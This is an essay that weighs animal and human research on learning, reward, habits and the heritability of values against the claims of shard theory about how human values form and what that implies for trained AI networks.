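The psychologist Mark Bouton has spent decades studying what happens to learned responses after they seem to have disappeared. In a typical experiment, rats in one chamber learn to fear a tone that comes before a shock. The experimenter then moves them to a chamber that looks and smells different and plays the tone without the shock until the fear fades, a process known as extinction. When the rats return to the first chamber, they fear the tone again, even though no shock has followed the tone since they left.

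Bouton and others call this renewal, and it also happens when rats have learned to press a lever for food. The animal still remembers the earlier lesson, but which lesson it acts on depends on where it is.

This is what we would expect if learned drives are contextual. But renewal also happens in a third chamber, where the rats have learned neither lesson. If both lessons were equally tied to their settings, the original one would have no advantage there. It seems that the first thing an animal learns about a signal carries over fairly well to new settings, while the later lesson that the signal no longer matters mostly stays where the animal learned it. Lever-pressing is somewhat more tied to its setting, and often weakens in a new chamber even without extinction.

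According to shard theory, a drive is active mainly in situations like those in which reinforcement formed it, regardless of the order of learning. Bouton's results suggest instead that the brain applies what it first learns quite broadly and ties later exceptions to the place where it learned them.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) studied extinction in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They taught mice that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half of the time. Some mice then heard A without sugar until they stopped licking to it. When A began to bring sugar again, they started licking again within a few trials, so the memory had survived. Other mice heard A without sugar while B continued to bring it. These mice relearned A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it.

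A popular explanation for why memories survive is that the brain assigns the old lesson and the new one to different contexts, which it infers even if the room hasn't changed. To test this, the researchers gave another group of mice five days of A without sugar, followed by days with only B and its sugar. If the explanation were right, the old memory of A should by then have been protected under its own context. But these mice also relearned A slowly. The researchers conclude that getting sugar without A had worn away the memory that A comes before sugar.

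If so, a drive can weaken because of what happens in situations that don't activate it. This probably happens in people too, so situational drives may be less isolated from each other than the word "shard" suggests.

An animal's situation also includes the state of its body. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats fill up on either food or sugar water before choosing between them. The dopamine response to the one they had just filled up on quickly fell, then recovered when they were hungry again. This dependence on the situation probably comes more from inborn hunger mechanisms than from past rewards.

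### Values that mislead people elsewhere

The best human evidence comes from experiments by Stefano Palminteri, Sophie Bavard and their colleagues, in which people learn by trial and error which of two symbols gives more reward. In a 2021 study by Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Palminteri, some pairs of symbols gave 10 points or nothing, and others gave 1 point or nothing. In each pair, the better symbol gave points 75% of the time and the worse one 25% of the time. The symbols in a 10-point pair were therefore worth 7.5 and 2.5 points on average, and those in a 1-point pair 0.75 and 0.25.

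The researchers then mixed up the pairs. People often chose the better low-stakes symbol, worth 0.75 points, over the worse high-stakes symbol, worth 2.5. They had learned the first as the right answer in its original pair and the second as the wrong one.

A simple model explains the mistake by assuming that people judge each payoff against the range of payoffs available in its pair. Winning 10 points in the high-stakes pair and winning 1 point in the low-stakes pair then both count as 1. The symbols end up with learned values of 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25, which contain no information about the stakes. People made more of these mistakes when the original learning was easier, which suggests that better learning in one situation can leave someone worse prepared for the next.

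In an earlier experiment by Palminteri and others, people who had seen the results of both options during learning tended to prefer a symbol that sometimes lost them money to one that sometimes won them money, if the losing symbol had been the better of its pair.

These results are hard to reconcile with a brain that values everything on a single scale. They support the idea that reinforcement produces values that fit the situation in which people learned them. But nothing in the experiments switched a drive on or off. People carried their values into the new choice and chose wrongly because they had learned those values on different scales. According to shard theory, a drive should mostly be inactive in unfamiliar situations. These experiments suggest a different danger, that the drive stays active and leads people to the wrong choice.

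### Wanting a shock

If reward circuits attach drives to whatever precedes their activity, it should be possible to make an animal want something harmful. Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Kent Berridge did this with rats in 2020. When a rat encountered a rod that delivered painful shocks, they used light to activate neurons in its central amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. Normal rats soon learn to avoid such a rod, but these rats kept returning to touch it and shocked themselves repeatedly. They also pursued cues associated with the shocks. The same method made other rats pursue only sugar or only cocaine.

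The attraction to the rod involved the brain's dopamine circuits as well as the amygdala. The stimulation also made rats more defensive when the researchers used it while the rats were learning to fear a signal. The same neurons could therefore contribute to desire or to fear, depending on the situation. This fits the claim that situations matter, but it fits less well with the idea of a signal that always strengthens whatever came before it.

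Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and some of the drugs for it imitate dopamine. Some patients who take these drugs start to gamble compulsively, including people who had rarely gambled before. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues examined 3,090 Parkinson's patients in a study published in 2010. Among those taking these drugs, 17.1% had a problem with gambling, shopping, sex or binge eating, compared with 6.9% of the others. The comparison can't prove that the drugs caused these problems, but the problems often ease when doctors reduce the dose.

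The prediction-error formula suggests one explanation. Losing a bet normally causes a dip in dopamine, which should make betting less attractive. A drug that stimulates dopamine receptors all day may hide the dip, so the patient still learns from wins but hardly from losses. The drug does not target gambling specifically, so what the patient comes to crave seems to depend on what they do while taking it, and shard theory is right about that.

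### Do people seek reward itself?

Turner argued that people usually come to want the things that led to reward, not reward itself. The rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains are an obvious problem for this claim. *From Reward to Anhedonia-Dopamine Function in the Global Mental Health Context* reports that in the original 1954 experiments, they pressed it up to 2,000 times an hour. But the few recorded human cases are more informative, because people can foresee the consequences better than rats can.

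In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath let a young man with electrodes in his brain press a button to stimulate it. The experiments are now notorious, partly because Heath was trying to change the man's sexual orientation. The man pressed the button as many as 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the staff took it away.

Russell Portenoy and colleagues described another case in 1986. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to treat her chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic feelings. At worst, she used the stimulator all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her access to the device, and each time she soon demanded it back.

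She understood what the device was doing to her, and she partly wanted to stop. Her behaviour looks a lot like the conflict between drives that Pope and Turner describe, but they expect a person's other drives to outweigh the pull of direct stimulation, and hers mostly didn't. These are only individual cases, and nobody knows how common such a reaction would be, but foresight evidently doesn't always protect a person who has already felt the stimulation.

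Addiction is a common example of the same thing. Schultz and colleagues noted that cocaine and amphetamine prolong the effects of dopamine. According to one theory, drugs like these keep learning from stopping when it normally would. In the example with the bell, the error shrank as the bell's value approached that of the juice. Suppose that a drug instead adds an error of 0.5 every time, however much the user expects. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of taking the drug rises by at least 0.25 per dose and never levels off. Dudhabhate and Costa mention this kind of explanation but say that researchers still debate it.

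Someone addicted to heroin wants its effect, and wouldn't settle for a powder that looked the same and did nothing. That effect is close enough to reward that it does little to defend Turner's claim to say that the addict wants heroin, a thing in the world, and not reward. The claim is more plausible for people who have never tried the drug.

But even a craving for heroin can depend on the situation. The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to it in Vietnam. Only 5% relapsed within ten months of coming home, and only 12% relapsed even briefly within three years. Shard theory would predict something like this, since the soldiers had left behind almost everything that had surrounded their drug use. They had also left behind a supply of cheap, pure heroin, which may explain a good part of the low relapse rate.

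## How much of what people value is inborn?

Reinforcement needs something inborn to start from, since a brain that responded to every event in the same way would have nothing to reinforce. Pope and Turner think this inborn part is small. They call the brain's reward circuitry "crude" and think that nearly everything else people care about comes from learning. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks genes shape much more of what people value. If he is right, human values may be scattered partly because evolution gave us many separate desires, and reinforcement explains less of the scatter.

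### Could genes make us afraid of death?

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that no gene could directly make people afraid of death, though such a gene would presumably spread. His argument starts with engineers who want an AI to care about trees. The AI will form a concept of trees during training, but nobody can tell beforehand which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. So the engineers can't write code in advance that reads off how many trees the AI thinks there are and rewards it for a higher number.

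Turner thinks the same obstacle applies to an inborn fear of death. Babies have no concept of death. When a child acquires one, the neurons that represent it depend on what else she has learned, and they probably differ from child to child. Genes therefore can't hardwire a circuit that makes her afraid when she thinks about death. Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about power, status, family and being cheated.

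The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye, by contrast, are in the same place in almost everybody, so genes could build a circuit that detects cute faces in those signals and delivers reward.

Pope also points out that the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs. Byrnes puts the number of connections in the brain at about 100 trillion, so genes can't specify each one individually. This doesn't show that values must be learned, because a short set of instructions can produce a complicated result, and specifying what to value might not take much information.

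Turner argues against the idea that people's brains are similar enough for a concept to end up in roughly the same place in everyone. He notes that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. Genes might also pick out a concept by example. They could encode a few rough images of trees, and a circuit could later identify the neurons that respond most strongly to those images. Nobody has found such a mechanism for trees, but it would not require the concept to be in the same place in every brain.

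Turner considers it unlikely but not impossible that genes have access to several interesting mental events. He first put the chance at about 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3% after reading about an old dispute over why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had considered pecking innate, but Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements chicks make inside the egg.

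One of the better objections also involves chicks. A newly hatched chick learns to follow its mother, although its genes can't specify what she looks like. One reader of Turner's essay suggested that an inborn circuit responds to something like a large moving thing nearby, which is nearly always the mother. The chick's brain then learns her appearance. If a human is there instead, the chick may follow the human. The reader thinks attraction, jealousy and empathy could develop in a similar way, from rough inborn cues that coincide with the right concept at the right age.

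Turner accepts this explanation of imprinting but says imprinting begins with something the senses detect directly. He can't think of a sensory cue that would reliably identify being cheated.

Another reader objected that animals had circuits for hunger, fear and mating long before they had a cortex. The reader argued that the cortex learns to predict the state of the body, and that this ordinary learning connects a concept like "dangerous man with a weapon" to the old fear circuits. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts.

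He makes a good argument against a direct link from genes to the idea of death. But genes might still indirectly influence what people value, and twin studies are one way to measure how much.

### What twin studies measure

In October 2022, Miller criticised shard theory as a relatively "blank slate" view of human nature. His broadest evidence comes from *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015), which combined nearly all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012. The 2,748 papers covered just over 500 distinct traits, or 17,804 if a trait is counted again each time another study measured it, and the average heritability was 0.49. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40%, which matches a review by Dawes and Weinschenk (2020). He also lists studies that found some heritability for religiousness, sensitivity to injustice and vegetarianism.

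Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. If political views are 40% heritable, it doesn't follow that genes determine 40% of any one person's politics. Heritability also doesn't measure whether a trait is inborn. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, but the heritability of the number of fingers is low, because most people who have fewer lost them in accidents. If everyone were born with the same fear of death, its heritability would be zero.

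Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Let *h*² be the heritability and *c*² the share of the differences that comes from growing up in the same family. In the simplest model, the correlations between twins are:

identical twins: *r*(I) = *h*² + *c*²

fraternal twins: *r*(F) = *h*²/2 + *c*²

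Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives *h*² = 2 × (*r*(I) − *r*(F)). The rest of the similarity between identical twins is *c*² = 2 × *r*(F) − *r*(I). Applying these formulas to the correlations that Polderman and colleagues report gives very different results for different kinds of trait:

| Kind of trait | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared family environment |
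|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Height | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | about 0 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The figure of 0.60 for all traits is higher than Miller's 0.49 because 0.49 is the average of the estimates in the original papers. Polderman and colleagues think those estimates are too low because of how researchers choose between statistical models.

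The last row, social values, is a problem for Miller. Social values were among the three groups of traits with the lowest heritability, and growing up in the same family seems to matter about twice as much for them as genes do. The data for this row are limited, so the true heritability could easily be near zero or near 0.4. The overall average is also weak evidence about values either way, because 62% of the traits were psychiatric, metabolic or cognitive.

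Studies of political attitudes usually find more genetic influence. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reviews earlier heritability estimates for conservatism, including 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women in a large study of twins and their relatives in Virginia. A study of twins who grew up apart found 0.56, which is harder to attribute to a shared home. Results also vary by attitude. *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which household upbringing strongly influenced people's desire for conformity but had much less influence on their preference for group dominance.

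Some of these estimates may be too high. The formulas assume that identical twins don't have more similar environments, or influence each other more, than fraternal twins do. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, tested this assumption with the earnings of American twins. The standard method suggested that genes had a substantial influence on whether someone worked for an employer that paid more than others for similar work. When the researchers left out twins who worked at the same firm, the estimated influence fell substantially, presumably because some twins had helped each other get hired. Twins can also influence each other's political opinions.

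Heritability also depends on the population. Genes account for a larger share of the differences between people when their environments are alike, as *Heritability of children's Secure Base Script Knowledge in middle childhood*, a twin study of attachment, points out. Only about 6% of the twin studies that Polderman and colleagues collected came from Asia, Africa and South America together, so the 40% figure can't be assumed to hold for human beings in general.

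Even so, genes almost certainly make some difference to what people value, because errors in the method are very unlikely to explain all of these results.

### Genes for opinions or genes for rewards?

Pope replied to Miller that he had already expected genes to explain about half of the variation in values. In his view, shard theory limits how genes can influence values, not how much. Genes can change how strongly someone responds to a reward, and over many years this can change what they care about. His example is domesticated foxes. Breeders could have selected for tameness only if foxes already differed genetically, and he thinks they differed in their reward circuits.

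Byrnes makes a similar point about his own tastes. He likes chocolate, a river near his home, a particular neighbour and thousands of other things. Genes may well have influenced these likings by affecting his sense of taste or beauty, though nobody thinks there is a gene for liking that river.

Genes can also affect what a person learns by changing what they notice. Another reader of Turner's essay mentioned newer research suggesting that people are born inclined to pay attention to snakelike shapes. Someone who notices snakes more often has more chances to learn to fear them. Psychologists once thought the fear itself might be inborn.

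Miller thinks the effect of age counts against this kind of reply. If genes only set up some reward circuits at birth and experience shaped everything else, heritability should fall as people get older. But the heritability of intelligence rises, from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, according to one review he cites. One study of conservatism found signs of genetic influence only after about age 20.

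Byrnes isn't surprised by the rising heritability. A girl might have inborn dispositions that would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but she won't become an authoritarian until she comes across those ideas. As an adult, she can also choose friends, jobs and books that suit her dispositions. Reward circuits also keep changing after birth, including during puberty. Across all the traits that Polderman and colleagues studied, however, heritability fell after adolescence, so the rise isn't a general rule.

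Miller also cites brain scans showing that genes influence the structure of the whole cortex, and takes this as evidence against Pope and Turner's assumption that the cortex starts out locally random. But that assumption concerns only the fine wiring, and scans can't show individual connections.

Twin studies can't show whether Miller or Pope is right, because identical twins would tend to share an opinion whether genes somehow wrote it into the brain or only made obedience or novelty a little more rewarding. The studies do refute the view that upbringing explains all the differences between people, which Pope never held. They don't support his theory either, since he says it probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

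Pope's side lacks a worked example. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what kind of reward could incline a person towards authoritarianism. Until someone can explain how a difference in reward leads to a difference in politics, the claim that genes act through reward is a reasonable guess with little support in the cases Miller finds most interesting.

The figures for family environment may be a bigger problem for shard theory than those for genes. Two children in the same home presumably get many of the same rewards, because the same parents smile at the same sorts of behaviour. If those rewards shaped their personalities, growing up together should make them more alike, but twin studies find almost no such effect on personality. A defender could say that small accidents early in life make siblings develop differently. This could be true, but it would make a person's history of reward even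 harder to reconstruct. Social values fit the theory better, because family environment does seem to affect them, although children could also be copying their parents.

### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes has a detailed proposal for how inborn reactions could become attached to learned concepts, and shard theory's proponents say they drew heavily on his work. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes the proposal in the magazine Asterisk.

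Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, can do very little at birth. Over a lifetime it builds a world model, makes plans and predicts how they will turn out. The steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly inborn. It supplies rewards and reflexes, and has its own crude form of vision. Its superior colliculus responds to movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing what the eyes see.

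Marblestone imagines making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, and in Byrnes's theory, much of that shame comes from a signal from the steering subsystem. But the steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist or admiration. This is the obstacle Turner described, and Byrnes thinks circuits he calls Thought Assessors overcome it.

A Thought Assessor learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as fear, crying or goosebumps. Suppose a child looks over the edge of a high wall, and the sight of the drop triggers an inborn fear reaction. The fear assessor receives input from a huge number of neurons in the learning subsystem. It keeps its connections to the neurons that were active just before the reaction and help predict it, while connections that don't help become weaker. After a few more frights, the assessor responds when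 the child merely thinks about falling, and its output can make the steering subsystem produce real fear.

When she later learns what death is, she will connect it with falls and other frightening things. The assessor may then respond to the thought of death too, although no gene specified where in her brain that thought would be. Byrnes doubts that people have an inborn fear of death, but he thinks that if they do, it must depend on learning in some indirect way.

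Laughter is one of Byrnes's best examples. He thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus makes animals laugh when they are safe apart from mild signs of danger, as when a playmate tickles them. Researchers have found circuits for this in rats. A baby laughs at peekaboo, and an adult may laugh at an awkward remark, because an assessor has learned to recognise much more abstract combinations of threat and safety.

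Byrnes expects hundreds or even thousands of these assessors. One predicts how good a thought is overall, which is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Each of the others learns to predict a particular reaction, whether or not anything rewarding happens.

Byrnes has also tried to work out which inborn drives make people care about each other. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you. For enemies these effects reverse, so their suffering becomes pleasant. He thinks inborn detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch give the brain its first idea of what counts as another person, and that learning then extends this idea, sometimes to flies or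 teddy bears.

This would complicate CHAI's example of the joke that makes a friend smile. If Byrnes is right, the smile is rewarding largely because the person already thinks of the other as a friend. The same smile from an enemy might be infuriating. Learned beliefs would then help determine what is rewarding. Byrnes calls this circuit "putative" and his account of it a sketch.

### Evidence from mice, flies and birds

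If most of the detail evolution built into the brain is in the steering subsystem, that part should have more varied cells than the rest. Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes would predict this. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, so their many cell types needn't mean there are many types of reward.

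Studies of particular circuits are more convincing. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and lead mice to seek more contact when reunited. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another circuit there that combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating. So at least some social motives have dedicated circuits in a part of the brain that is mostly inborn, though loneliness in mice is very different from shame in humans.

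Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. Each kind sends signals to its own part of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations. The standard prediction-error formula has a single number for reward, so it leaves out most of this variety. Marblestone thinks the arrangement suggests an ancient system for training many assessors at once. The number and wiring of these neurons are well established, but his explanation of what they are for is a guess.

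Birdsong offers perhaps the best evidence that an inborn reward can depend on something learned. A young songbird memorises the song of an older bird and then practises it thousands of times, without needing food as a reward. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes out closer to the remembered song or further from it. The urge to copy is therefore inborn, but the standard for success is a memory. The response also depends on who is listening, because the bird's brain suppresses these error signals when it sings to a potential mate.

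None of this shows that the human brain contains Thought Assessors, or that pride and shame depend on them. Their number and location are conjectures. Marblestone himself calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and thinks testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

A computer model shows that simple inborn cues can be enough for learning to recognize hands and the direction of gaze, without an inborn concept of either. In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman proposed that babies have an inborn detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The thing causing the movement is usually a hand, so the model can use these events to learn what hands look like. It can then learn to tell where people are looking by assuming that they tend to look at what their hands are doing.

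### A craving without a history

The salt experiment that Pope discussed on AXRP, which Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013, shows more directly that a drive can appear without a history of reward. Pope said the rats went back to the sprayer, but they actually went to a metal lever, which makes the result more striking.

One lever came out of the wall shortly before a salty solution flowed into the rat's mouth, and a different lever came out before sugar. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and shrank away from the salt lever. But once drugs had made them crave salt, they jumped on the salt lever and gnawed it the next time it appeared, before they had tasted any salt while craving it.

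A learner that stored only one value for each lever would have kept avoiding this one until it discovered that salt now tasted good. The rats must have learned that the lever meant salt. The inborn salt predictor in Pope's explanation would be one of Byrnes's Thought Assessors. The result doesn't prove that such a circuit exists, because the rats could have used their world model in some other way.

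Salt is a basic bodily need, though, so we can't infer that people have equally specific inborn drives towards kindness or justice.

For a while, there seemed to be good evidence that babies prefer those who help others to those who hinder them. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies were then allowed to reach for one of the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Many people took this as a sign of an inborn moral sense.

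ManyBabies 4, a 2024 replication by 37 laboratories, didn't find the preference for helpers. The researchers analysed the choices of 567 babies between about five and a half and ten and a half months old. Among babies who saw characters help or hinder another character, about 49% chose the helper. Among those who instead saw the characters push an object without eyes, about 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither result differed reliably from chance.

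The new study used videos instead of the original's live puppets, which might have made the scene less engaging. But a study of 567 babies is much better evidence than one of 28, and the hill experiment is no longer proof that people are born preferring those who help. This removes one argument for an elaborate set of inborn social values. It doesn't count much against Byrnes, whose proposed drives concern friends, enemies and other people's opinion of oneself, and don't require a baby to judge how one stranger treats another.

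### Is the reward circuitry crude?

Byrnes says he wouldn't have used the word. He guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Pope and Turner are therefore probably right that most of what people want isn't specified by their genes. But thousands of lines would describe much more than a few circuits for sugar and warmth, and some of that circuitry seems to make reward depend on the state of the body, who else is present, or what the person has already learned.

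On present evidence, inborn signals are better described as elaborate, at least in mice and songbirds, and it would be odd if humans were much simpler. This supports step 1's denial that a single explicit objective lies behind human values, because dozens of inborn signals look even less like one objective than a few do. But it is a problem for the claim that reinforcement scattered those values. Hunger, loneliness and the need for salt are separate before an animal learns anything, and each becomes active in its own circumstances. A learner with a single source of reward wouldn't start with those divisions, so any scattering of its values would have to come entirely from learning.

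## Do people also act on explicit goals?

Step 3 of the argument is the prediction that trained networks will have diffuse, situational values with no explicit objective behind them, because people's values are like that. But people also act on explicit goals, such as saving for a house, training for a marathon or quitting smoking on a date they chose months before. The more such goals guide people, the less their behavior supports the prediction.

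### Pressing for food that has gone bad

Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets. It seems to press because it wants the pellets, but reinforcement could have produced the same behaviour without giving the rat a goal. Because food has followed pressing, the sight of the lever may now trigger pressing whether or not the rat expects food.

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it declines when its outcome loses value, and a habit if it continues regardless. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson published a way to tell the two apart, called outcome devaluation, which *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) treats as the standard test. Once a rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets, the experimenter makes the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them.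 The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, so it can't learn from the test itself. If it was pressing to get pellets, it should press less.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for pellets they no longer want, but after long training they keep pressing. So rats seem to start out acting for a result, and repetition gradually turns the action into a habit. In Pope and Turner's story, the baby develops in the opposite order, starting with something close to a reflex and learning to plan later. The rat evidence suggests that an animal can have a goal before it has a habit, though it doesn't refute the story, because a laboratory rat isn't a newborn.

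Goal-directed actions and habits also depend on different parts of the brain. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, animals with damage to the inner part of the upper striatum can't adjust when an outcome changes in value, while rats with damage to the neighbouring outer part keep adjusting even after very long training. The paper also suggests that an animal could adjust without thinking ahead step by step, by storing which situations tend to follow which and combining this with what each is worth to it now. So a rat that stops pressing is taking the result into account, but it may not be deliberating.

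### The two-step task

For *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a game that separates planning from simple reinforcement. Seventeen people played about 200 rounds each.

Each round begins with a choice between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A usually leads to a pink screen and B to a blue one, but 30% of the time each leads to the other screen. On either screen, the player picks one of two more symbols, which may pay out money. The chances of a payout change slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

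Now suppose that a player chooses A, lands on blue by an unusual turn, and wins. Simple reinforcement strengthens the choice that came before the win, so it favours choosing A again. A player who plans should switch to B, because blue now looks better and B is the more reliable way to get there. For example, if the win raises the player's estimate of blue from 0.5 to 0.7, while pink stays at 0.5, the sums are:

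value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

The players did some of both. They tended to repeat a choice that had led to money, but this tendency was weaker when an unusual turn had come in between. Daw and colleagues fitted a formula in which each choice depends on a weighted average:

value = *w* × (planned value) + (1 − *w*) × (reinforced value)

The median player gave planning a weight of 39% and simple reinforcement 61%.

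The researchers also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, which tracks reward prediction errors, reflected planning as well as simple reinforcement, and it reflected planning more in people who planned more. On the usual theory, it should have reflected only simple reinforcement. The result is hard to reconcile with a reinforcement system that works separately from a person's plans.

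*Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) found a similar mixture in people with alcohol use disorder. Those with severe problems planned about as much as those with mild ones.

But the mixture may depend on how well people understand the game. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) gave players more detailed instructions, and the players' choices then showed little or no sign of simple reinforcement. They also showed that someone who always plans but misunderstands the game can look as if they act partly on habit, and many players did misunderstand it.

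Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022) instead simplified the game and let people learn how it worked by playing, without explaining it. At first, players mostly repeated choices that had been rewarded. After 900 rounds, only 10 of 67 healthy volunteers showed clear signs of planning. The researchers then explained the game to 41 of the people who weren't planning, and 21 of them started to. Of the other 16, who got no explanation, one did.

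These players had already learned some of what they needed to plan. Even in the first session, they pressed the next key faster after a usual turn than after an unusual one (about 0.40 seconds versus 0.51), so they were anticipating where the game would take them. Most of them didn't use this knowledge to choose. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also checked whether their players might be planners with mistaken beliefs, as Hare and Feher da Silva would suggest. Simple reinforcement fitted the choices better than any of the three kinds of mistaken belief they tried.

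Asking what fraction of human behaviour is planned therefore makes little sense. People who have to learn a game from its rewards behave much as Pope and Turner would expect, but many of the same people plan once they know the rules. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports that the demands of the environment also affect which strategy people use.

### Five failures to create a habit

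If reinforcement builds human behaviour out of habits, it should be easy to give someone a new habit. But until 2018, only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people's actions less sensitive to devaluation, a drop in how much they value the reward. In that study, by Elizabeth Tricomi and others, people learned to press keys for snacks and then ate their fill of one of them. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one day.

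De Wit and her co-authors failed in all five attempts to get an effect like this. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, in full view. Practising 33 times with each signal instead of twice didn't make people more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal.

Two of the five were close copies of Tricomi's experiment. In the Dutch one, people who trained for a day pressed the keys about 2,100 times on average, and people who trained for three days about 11,400 times. Each person then ate as much as they liked of either M&Ms or popcorn, and both groups cut back on pressing for that snack to a similar extent. In a faster test afterwards, the researchers asked people to press only for the snack they still wanted. Out of 27 chances for each snack, people pressed about 22 times for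 that snack and fewer than three times for the other.

De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people lack habits. Their participants sometimes pressed for things they no longer wanted, and three days of training may be too short to form a habit, which took 66 days on average in one diary study. The experiment's design may also have kept participants goal-directed, since rats that learn two different actions stay goal-directed even after long training.

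Alternatively, practice may have created habits that people overrode. This might explain why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose goal-directed control seems to be weaker, have shown habits after extra practice in one of the same tasks. If so, people can have local drives that have little effect on their behavior when planning is working well.

Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, had more success by moving the experiment onto people's phones. Players could open an app whenever they liked to look for gold, which was worth real money, and each visit had a small cost. Some players learned from a message on the third day, and others on the tenth, that their warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day would be worthless. Visits then fell by an estimated 88% or so after short training and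 72% to 77% after long training, based on the researchers' statistical model.

Practice did make the behaviour more habitual, but even people with long training mostly stopped. The people who used the app most also adapted best. This is odd if reward and repetition form habits, since these people had the most of both. Gera and colleagues suggest that very motivated people are better at resisting a habit when it stops being useful.

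There may be quicker methods. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes inflexible, habit-like responses after a single session of about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment and 30% in another.

Outside the laboratory, habits are easier to find, and some look a lot like contextual drives. In a field experiment that de Wit and her co-authors cite, people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than people with weaker habits, even when it was stale. In a meeting room, habit strength made no such difference. Old habits are also hard to break by planning. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* mentions a study in which people made if-then plans ("if X happens, I will do Y"). The plans broke an association that the researchers had trained for five days, but they didn't stop people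 smoking.

### Learning from other people

In Castro-Rodrigues's experiment, one explanation helped most players more than 900 rounds of reward did. Shard theory barely addresses this kind of learning. Bose, who raised the problem of imitation, thinks the theory also neglects conscious thought and deliberate attention.

Reward affects attention. In a 2016 experiment that Bose describes, colours that had earned people money later captured their attention, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. But people can also decide what to attend to, as when a student makes herself listen to a dull lecture. Bose argues that conscious thought can connect experiences that conditioning would have left separate. Someone on a diet can turn down juice at home, at work and at a party because her plan covers all three. But Bose describes conscious thought as only an occasional interference,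 and points out that nobody would need to diet if it always overcame the desire for sweets.

Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning, accepts that simple reinforcement produces situational habits, but thinks most of what we call values comes through language. On his account, a child learns what "honesty" and "loyalty" mean the way she learns what "chair" means, by predicting the speech and behaviour around her. Adults repeatedly pair some of these concepts with words like "good" and "right", which already have pleasant associations for her, and those associations spread to the concepts. When she later asks herself what she should do, her world model supplies an answer that mostly reflects her culture.

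Millidge thinks this matters most for people whose basic needs are met. Hunger and cold make it clear what to do, but people who are warm and well fed get few strong rewards from day to day, so culture can influence them a lot. He uses the same idea to explain why political opinions come in bundles. Someone who approves of one policy and constantly hears it mentioned alongside another tends to start approving of the second too, even if the two have no logical connection.

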